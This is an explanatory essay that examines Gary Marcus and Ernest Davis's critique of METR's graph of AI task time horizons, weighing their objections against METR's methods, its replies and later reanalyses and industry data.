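# Gary Marcus's critique of METR's graph of AI task time horizons

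## What does METR's graph show, and what did Marcus and Davis object to?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit institute in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. In March 2025 it published a graph of AI progress whose vertical axis shows each system's "time horizon" rather than a test score. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. The horizontal axis shows when each model came out, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. The points lie close to a line along which the time horizon doubles about every seven months.

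Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis replied that spring in a post on Marcus's Substack. Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. He has long doubted that making language models larger will lead to general intelligence. A month before METR's graph came out, he argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that scaling alone had failed to produce it. Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, specializes in commonsense reasoning, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that computers have mostly lacked. The two have worked together since 2012, according to the website of their book *Rebooting AI*.

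Much of their quarrel with METR turns on how it gets from thousands of test runs to a single number for each model.

### How METR makes a point on the graph

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind METR's graph, used 170 tasks from three sources. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research problems in machine learning, each meant to take eight hours. The other 66, the "software atomic actions" or SWAA tasks, take people between one second and 30 seconds. METR wrote these because the oldest models fail everything longer than a minute, so it could not have placed those models on the graph without very short tasks.

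At the bottom of the range, a three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. A program scores every answer.

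METR then needs to know how long each task takes a human. For HCAST, it paid skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR recorded their screens to catch cheating. For SWAA, METR employees timed themselves on the tasks. In all, the paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

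METR calculates the human time for a task as the geometric mean of only the successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. A single very slow attempt therefore raises the geometric mean less than it would raise the ordinary average. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no usable baseline, so its researchers estimated the time. METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours, because the people who attempted them were told to get the best score they could and there was no set point at which they were finished.

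AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. For tasks with a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, and an attempt that falls just short still counts as a failure. On HCAST, the mark is the target the baseliners were aiming for. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the task. GPT-2 could not work with the scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, on the reasonable ground that the far more capable GPT-3 had also scored zero on them.

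Many tasks belong to families of near-copies, such as making a 3-by-3 crossword and making a 5-by-5 one. To keep large families from dominating, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size before fitting the curve, so nine similar tasks together count as much as three unrelated ones.

For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on short tasks down to near-certain failure on long ones:

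p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and p is the predicted chance that the model completes it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, which METR plots on the graph. The value of β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

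Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 for each doubling of task length (using base-2 logarithms). A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the expression inside σ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the predicted chance of success is about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the expression is −1.2 and the chance is about 23%. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, is where the expression equals about 1.39. That is 2.3 halvings below an hour, or roughly 12 minutes. So a model with an "hour-long" horizon should be fairly dependable only on tasks up to about a fifth that length. A smaller β would widen the gap between the two horizons.

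METR's method comes from the theory of educational testing, with one change. Test designers usually infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes humans, and uses the AI results to estimate only h and β.

METR has corrected the common misreading that the horizon measures how long an AI system can work unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps the graph current, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR (2026), a note by one of the paper's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of one person's step-by-step labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

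The 50% is a success rate across tasks of a given length, so a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a later model with a horizon of a little over two hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The result in March 2025

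The highest point on the original graph was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Its slope corresponds to a doubling every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days), or about 3.3-fold growth per year. The 80% horizons are much shorter but double at nearly the same pace, every 213 days.

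The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, which randomly resamples the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculates the trend each time. It accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but not for the possibility that the whole suite differs from real work, which Kwa and colleagues discuss separately. Any one model's horizon is much less certain than the slope. If the suite's one-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the line will shift up without its slope changing much, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point.

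Marcus and Davis had access to these numbers and an update from April. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), changed the doubling time slightly, to 207 days, and gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 110 minutes.

The paper also projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one month of human labour (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031, if the trend held and the results carried over to real software work.

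### What set off the post

METR announced the work on 19 March with a blog post and a tweet, and the tweet spread widely. On 16 April OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. METR added both to the graph the same day, and the new data points suggested that progress was faster than the seven-month trend. The graph spread on social media again and reached the *Financial Times*.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Davis were reacting to this second wave at least as much as to the paper. They quote one tweet predicting that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest" cognitive tasks that take people over an hour. They thought that asking a model to circle the letter r in "strawberry" would refute such a claim, since language models had become notorious for getting trivial exercises of this sort wrong.

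The post was probably published on 2 or 3 May 2025, because a snapshot of the feed reader Bored Reading from about 9 May shows it as six days old. Davis dates it to April 2025 in *Writings for a general audience*, his own list of publications. Marcus and Davis signed the post jointly and wrote in the closing line that they miss the days when people took peer review seriously.

Marcus and Davis praise the underlying work, despite putting "hardly makes sense" in their title. They call some of it "terrific" and describe the slow process by which experts proposed, vetted and edited the problems. (They count 107 problems, but the paper has 170.) They approve of METR's decision to keep most of the tasks unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them. One published example particularly impressed them, a payment-processing system that has to match transactions across time zones and currencies.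 Its specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours 37 minutes. They recommend reading the paper and think it mostly describes its limits responsibly.

Marcus and Davis object to the tone of the blog post and the tweets, which they think dropped the paper's qualifications. The wording does differ, but less than they suggest. The paper's abstract makes its forecast conditional on the results carrying over to real-world software tasks. The blog post, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), opens with a forecast about software tasks that lacks this condition, and its conclusion refers to "month-long projects" without mentioning software. It does warn of "substantial model error" and refers readers to the paper for the limitations.

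### The three objections

Marcus and Davis first object that the graph's vertical axis is arbitrary. They argue that how long a task takes a person depends on so many things besides difficulty that one reasonable set of tasks might give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another a horizon of 20 minutes. METR's graph puts it at four minutes. They also object that METR tested only software tasks, which may be a poor guide to other kinds of thinking, especially if AI companies have been producing extra training data aimed at software benchmarks. Finally, they argue that nobody can use the graph to predict what future AI will be able to do, because it does not show which questions computers will be able to answer, or when.

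Marcus and Davis base their objection to prediction on their objection to the graph's vertical axis. If the quantity on that axis has no clear meaning, then neither does a line drawn through it, however straight it is or however far someone extends it. They do not argue in the post that the doubling has to stop.

Marcus made that argument a year later in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his May 2026 response to a new edition of the graph. He assumed for the sake of argument that METR had made the graph carefully, and objected to people assuming that a rising curve will keep rising at the same rate. He calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy," because a baby that doubles its weight in its first four months will not keep doubling it every few months until it leaves for college. This objection doesn't depend on the 2025 one about the vertical axis, which would apply even if the doubling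 never slowed down.

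## Is human time a sensible measure of how hard a task is for AI?

METR marks example tasks along the vertical axis of its graph to give readers a feel for the scale. Answering a question is at 15 seconds, counting the words in a passage is at two minutes, and finding a fact on the web is at 11 minutes. Marcus and Davis base their main argument on these labels. They accept that each time is presumably an average for the version of the task in METR's collection, but argue that other versions could take far more or less time. Counting words takes longer if the passage is longer, or if it is in a script whose word breaks the reader doesn't know. How quickly someone answers a question depends on its length, the reasoning it requires, how well the person knows the subject, and what tools they have.

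Marcus and Davis doubt that a model's success rate follows this mixture of influences with any precision. They therefore think GPT-4's horizon could be 30 seconds on one reasonable collection of counting and question-answering tasks and 20 minutes on another, a 40-fold difference.

They also ask where songwriting would go on the graph. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years, and an average of those times wouldn't describe either case. I find this the weaker example because the two men were writing different songs and no test could show that either song was finished.

 

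METR gives everyone the same instructions, and a program checks whether they succeeded. Their times still differ, but far less than Dylan's and Cohen's. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

A footnote to the post misdescribes why METR uses human time. According to Marcus and Davis, METR argues that models do worse on "messy" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, and that human time is a rough measure of messiness. They object that counting the words in a long passage takes people a long time but isn't messy, and that early versions of GPT couldn't count a dozen words. That would be a fair counterexample to such an argument, but Kwa and colleagues instead justify using human time because it predicts whether models succeed. They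 scored messiness separately and found that models did worse on messier tasks even after controlling for length, so human time only partly captures messiness.

### METR's replies

Beth Barnes of METR replied in the comments on the post, and Davis responded there. Barnes explained that the labels refer to specific tasks, and that the word-counting task is a coding exercise for an agent that can run programs. She agreed that someone could probably put together a set of tasks to produce any time horizon they liked, but argued that in a reasonably varied set that isn't contrived, tasks that take people longer will tend to be harder for models. She wrote that if all you know about two coding tasks is that one took a person a minute and the other eight hours, you should bet heavily on the agent doing better at the one-minute task.

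Davis replied that a passage has no natural length. He timed himself counting about 200 words in two minutes. If GPT-4 had an even chance of counting 200 words correctly in March 2023, and that length doubled every seven months, models would reach 100,000 words in about 2028. But models that could call other software had been able to count passages of almost any length since at least July 2023, so progress on a word-counting scale would look like one enormous jump.

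Davis could not suggest a better axis. He thinks AI programs' capabilities are too varied for any single scale to compare usefully. Barnes agreed that the horizon reduces a great deal to one number and would be a poor guide to the whole history of computing. But she thought recent language-model agents resemble each other, and people, closely enough for the horizon to help with forecasts about research and engineering done on a computer.

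METR has since published a rule that excludes the word-counting case. Its FAQ defines a task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many readers could likewise split up the work of finding a phrase in a ten-million-word text or counting its words, so a longer text doesn't make a longer task in METR's sense. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This definition deals with the word-counting example, but part of the broader objection stands, because human time works as a measure only for tasks whose length comes from steps that depend on one another.

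In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein explained why METR wants to measure difficulty in human time. Models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, but often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. A scale based on how few people can do a task would miss that weakness. METR therefore times people who already have the relevant expertise, hoping that their times better reflect the number of actions a task requires.

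The host, Daniel Filan, objected that this could put tasks of very different difficulty at the same point on the scale. Multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Rein called the matter "still very much an open area". He said that one of METR's tasks, finding two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, depends more on expertise than on a long series of steps.

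### How well human time predicts success

On METR's tasks, human time predicts how often models succeed. Kwa and colleagues plotted the average success rate of all their models against the logarithm of human time and got an R² of 0.83 (their text gives about 0.80), meaning that human time accounts for 83% of the variation in that average. Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Both results are evidence against the idea that human time is a mix of factors irrelevant to AI.

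Still, the R² makes the relationship look tighter than it is for any one model, because averaging across models smooths out their individual quirks. The tasks also range from one second to 30 hours. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate picking out a filename from a day of programming, so human time could predict very little within parts of that range even if the R² over the whole range is high.

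In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the systems. The curve was close to METR's straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that difficulty for AI barely rose with human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. On data held back from the fitting, their models scored better than a METR-style straight line on all 12 measures they used.

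GPT-4's four-minute time horizon falls within the flat stretch. If four-minute and 15-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, small changes in the tasks or the fitted curve could move GPT-4's horizon from four minutes to 15, and Marcus and Davis were right to distrust the number. Their 30-second collection is less plausible, at least for tasks like METR's, because difficulty again rises with human time below two minutes.

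Nguyen and Fithian also estimated an ability score for each system before converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore record ability well but have the minutes in the wrong places on part of its axis. That is somewhat reassuring about the overall shape of the curve, but the purpose of using human time was to express ability in minutes.

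*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends the objection to every measure of AI capability. Lewis argues that none has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, we can't say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. METR's scale clearly lacks this property in the flat stretch, but we can still conclude that newer models can do longer software tasks than older ones could.

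Marcus and Davis also complain that we can't use the graph to predict which questions a computer will be able to answer. METR would agree about individual tasks. It says in its FAQ that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do everything a person can do in two hours, and on most tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the system either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated attempts at one task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if human time alone determined the chance of success. Something other than length usually determines whether a system can do a given task. Human time can be used to estimate the success rate across a group of tasks, much as life insurers use age to estimate the death rate across a group of customers.

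### Where substitutes for human time fail

Timing people is expensive, so researchers are tempted to use easier substitutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reports two that worked badly.

The length of a video had only a weak effect on how well AI models answered questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On that trend, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage explained this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video bears on the answer. The length of the relevant footage made no clear difference either. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video, and a person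 can skip through the footage anyway.

The other was the price of freelance programming jobs in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship to price, though one would expect a job's price to reflect the hours it takes. This is the more troubling failure because the jobs look much like METR's own tasks. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's paper, wrote in a METR note in January 2026 that he still didn't know why it happened.

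These results show that METR can't assume tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI, though neither shows that measured human time would have failed to predict difficulty on the same tasks. METR now leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The typical figure on METR's own suite is about 1.8.

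### Whose time?

Even where human time predicts AI success well, the time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's code. Outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A horizon of one hour for a newcomer might therefore be only a few minutes for someone who knows the project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

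METR's baselines also leave out failed attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If five people try a task and only the two fastest finish, the recorded time understates how long the task takes the group as a whole. Kwa defends the choice by saying that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Rein would like to use the failures, but thinks METR would need more attempts at each task to do so properly.

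Some tasks have no usable measurements of how long they take people, so experts' estimates are used instead. These estimates made up 29% of the human times in the enlarged suite that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed. METR's Barry compared such estimates with measured times where he had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post from November, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much these problems could change the results. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

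### Level and slope

The doubling time barely changes because METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale. Suppose every human time in the suite is 40 times too long, which is the gap between Marcus and Davis's two collections. Every horizon is then also 40 times too long, but the slope stays the same. A factor of 40 is about 5.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, AI would reach any given horizon about 37 months later than the graph suggests.

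In his January note, Kwa still defends the long-run trend, in which horizons double every six to seven months, and considers it more important than any model's exact horizon. He concedes that the individual estimates are imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thinks different conventions for handling the baselines could change horizons by more than a quarter, and he sees little sense in caring whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

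An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task changes the slope. If the true time is proportional to the recorded time raised to some power k, the true doubling time is the measured one divided by k. Kwa argues that this matters little over the whole graph, because the tasks cover a range of roughly 10,000 to one, or about 13 doublings. If METR's times were accurate for the shortest tasks and rose steadily to twice the true value for the longest, the true range would be 12 doublings, and the doubling time would be about seven and a half months instead of seven.

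Kwa and colleagues found a much larger distortion when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which annotators estimated the human times. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. They think the annotators probably underestimated human times most on the easiest problems, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep.

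Errors in the human times for long tasks are the main worry when measuring progress over short periods. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that METR has to guess these times more often than those for shorter tasks. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with warning that a systematic error in them could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. Kwa says horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, doubling every three and a half months. If METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest tasks, the real growth would be threefold, with a doubling about every five and a half months.

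Barry thinks the longest recorded times are probably too long, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. His rough correction, which he warns is very uncertain, lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40% and has little effect on models before Opus 4.5. ErnestScribbler points to a possible opposite error. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and AI would be improving faster than the graph shows. METR hasn't published the data needed to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

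## Does the graph say anything about work beyond well-defined software tasks?

METR's graph covers only tasks with clear instructions and an answer that a program can score, and nearly all of them are in software. Marcus and Davis raised this objection in 2025, and it would hold even if the human times were perfectly accurate. Marcus returned to the point in May 2026, after METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph. He wrote that nothing in the graph shows that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

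He also objected that the graph requires success only half the time, so it doesn't address unreliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI.

### What METR claimed

The charge that METR dropped the paper's qualifications is unfair when it comes to reliability. METR wrote in its blog post that the best models of March 2025 could "only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long", and that they could not directly substitute for human labour or dependably handle even low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

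The charge is stronger on software. The same post forecasts that "generalist autonomous agents" will perform a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continues for another two to four years. It also says the method measures progress across "diverse domains", although the tasks were all software or research problems. Nathan Witkin thinks METR's first thread on X was worse. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer, he calls the thread's wording misleading because METR had measured only whether AI can sometimes complete contrived software tasks.

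Others have claimed more than METR did. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a news story from the British radio station Coast FM, credited METR with finding that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR's finding was much narrower, that the length of certain tasks AI can complete doubles in that time. In its FAQ, METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs.

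### Other kinds of work

METR's main evidence on the objection that its graph applies only to software is the July 2025 study that found video length and freelance prices to be poor substitutes for human time. METR took nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some basis for estimating human time, and used a separate method to analyze data on Tesla's self-driving software. For many benchmarks, only an overall score is public, which isn't enough to work out both a model's horizon and how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. In those cases, METR assumed the average steepness from its own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's.

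Time horizons on science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. METR's software tasks fell in the middle of this group. Horizons for computer use, which involves clicking and typing through websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, which put them about two years behind. Part of the gap may come from inaccurate mouse clicks, to which the researchers who built OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures they examined. Such errors might not explain the similar gap on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image of it.

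The time horizon for self-driving doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in five years, compared with nearly 400-fold if it doubled every seven months. Both rates are exponential, so METR could accurately report that it had found no domain with clearly slower-than-exponential progress. But for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular job, the difference between the two rates matters far more than the fact that both are exponential.

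A reader who replied to Witkin thought this study had probably refuted the prediction that the trend wouldn't extend beyond software. The study does show that METR's own tasks aren't an isolated case. However, a computer can check the answers to science questions and contest problems, just as it can for METR's tasks. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success). It adds that people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the benchmarks test.

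Some of the human times were also rough estimates. For a 15-question mathematics contest, METR estimated how a good student should divide the three hours among the questions, relying on a researcher who had sat the exam four times.

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Marcus's film example is therefore a good reply to people who treat the graph as a measure of general intelligence, but METR could accept it without changing its claims.

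The same is true of the one numerical forecast in his 2026 post. Marcus expected Mythos to score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which he describes as measuring the percentage of online tasks a bot can do. Since METR expects horizons to differ widely between fields, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software could fail most paid online work without contradicting the graph. A low score would count against the people who panicked, but it would count against METR's view that other fields show similar trends only if scores stayed low through several generations of models.

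### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. As Witkin acknowledges, METR says so in its paper. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few require using a limited resource sparingly. A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task that takes people a minute or longer on them. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but METR found that they were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, though the trend on the messier ones was noisier.

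Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result. Doing so would have given readers in March 2025 a better sense of what agents could do at work. But it wouldn't have changed the trend much, and the 30% figure applies only to the models METR had tested by then.

The messiness comparison is limited because a program scored the messy tasks too. METR later found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when scoring covers the overall quality of the work as well as whether it passes automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be something a colleague would refuse to use. This finding is stronger evidence for Marcus and Davis than the messiness scores, because it concerns the part of software work that METR's main method leaves out.

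METR's experiment on changes to its own code supports the same conclusion. The contractors took at least five times as long as the maintainers, so an agent that can do five hours of a contractor's work may be replacing only an hour or less of a maintainer's time. Witkin uses this to argue that METR overstates how much labour AI can replace. METR's comparison with a new hire or freelancer shows that it partly agrees.

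Witkin also argues that using experts' completion times would reduce the estimated lengths of long tasks more than those of short ones, so true progress would be slower than the graph suggests. That is possible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

Witkin also questions the secrecy of the tasks, which Marcus and Davis had praised. About a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families used for the graph. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. He concludes that almost two-thirds of the graph's HCAST tasks carry some risk of contamination, meaning that they may have been in models' training data. But his count is 60% of the families he could check, and families vary in size. A public solution also doesn't prove that a model memorized it. Still, public solutions are more likely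 to be in newer models' training data, so contamination could make the trend steeper as well as raise individual horizons.

### Success half the time

METR answers the reliability complaint with the 80% horizon, which in the original data was much shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at almost exactly the same pace. So on METR's tasks, models up to March 2025 were becoming more reliable about as fast as they were taking on longer work. This addresses one version of Marcus's objection, that the headline trend might hide a lack of progress on reliability, but not his complaint that 80% is also too low for many uses.

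METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, since a model can't succeed 99% of the time if 2% of the tasks are impossible.

With the same β of 0.6, METR's formula gives the hypothetical model with a one-hour horizon a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds. Such figures would be fragile because they depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve at its far end. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, but it hasn't measured one, and Marcus is right that the data don't exist.

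The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also be widening. The 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figures for GPT-5 were two hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of about 5.5. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes and one hour three minutes, a ratio of almost 14. That last ratio could be well off, because METR corrected a fitting mistake the following month and its estimates at this length are very uncertain. If the gap is in fact widening, models have been gaining the ability to do some very long tasks faster than they have become reliable at shorter ones. The matching doubling times of 2025 would then be a poor reason to be confident about reliability now.

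How much a 50% success rate matters depends on how the model is used. Repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail, so a model with a 50% rate is closer to being reliable on half the tasks than to having an even chance on each. But it is hard to know beforehand which half a new task belongs to. A commenter on Marcus's post observed that a researcher who checks every output can discard the failures, but a company that sends output straight to customers can't.

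Marcus also used the 80% standard to dismiss the forecaster Peter Wildeford's worry that Mythos had "broken" the graph by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus replied that plenty of room remains if METR requires 80% or 95% success. His reply was fair in May, but a month later METR (2026) ran the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did still occasionally misread nuanced instructions.

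### Real work inside the AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents finish, without human help, the tasks that the company's own researchers delegate to them. It groups the tasks by how long each would take a person. The table gives the results as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

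| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the type of work. In October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

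Applying METR's formula to the midpoints of the two time bands gives rough estimates of the implied horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are imprecise because each month has only two data points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the pattern fits Marcus's suspicion that the 50% horizon can grow quickly while the horizon for dependable success barely changes.

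Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google discredit forecasts built on METR's graph. He calculates that, at 80% success, the forecasts imply time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

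Naam estimated the long horizons in these ratios himself rather than taking them from METR's measurements. He extrapolated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. For the best model available on 1 September, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. OpenAI's figure is therefore about 12 minutes, close to the rough estimate above.

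Naam's critics have objected that the ECI may be the wrong measure to start from, and that Anthropic, which has published much less of this kind of data, may be far ahead. They have also objected that some tasks are impossible, which could matter a great deal for the 80% horizon. If a fifth of what researchers delegate can't be done as requested, perhaps because the idea is bad or a file is missing, no agent will reach 80% on tasks of any length. METR, by contrast, knows that most of its tasks have been completed by at least one person. A low 80% horizon on real work may therefore partly reflect impossible requests.

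Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. This conclusion is closer to Naam's view than to the forecasts he criticizes.

A 30- or 40-fold gap is less surprising than Naam makes it sound, since METR had found a larger one for computer use and expected wide variation elsewhere. His evidence on growth is more damaging, because METR's defenders have generally relied on the claim that the trend is sound even if the level isn't. That defence looks reasonable on OpenAI's figures at a 50% success rate, but weak at 80%.

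### Tasks that need judgment

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update that partly addressed the software objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

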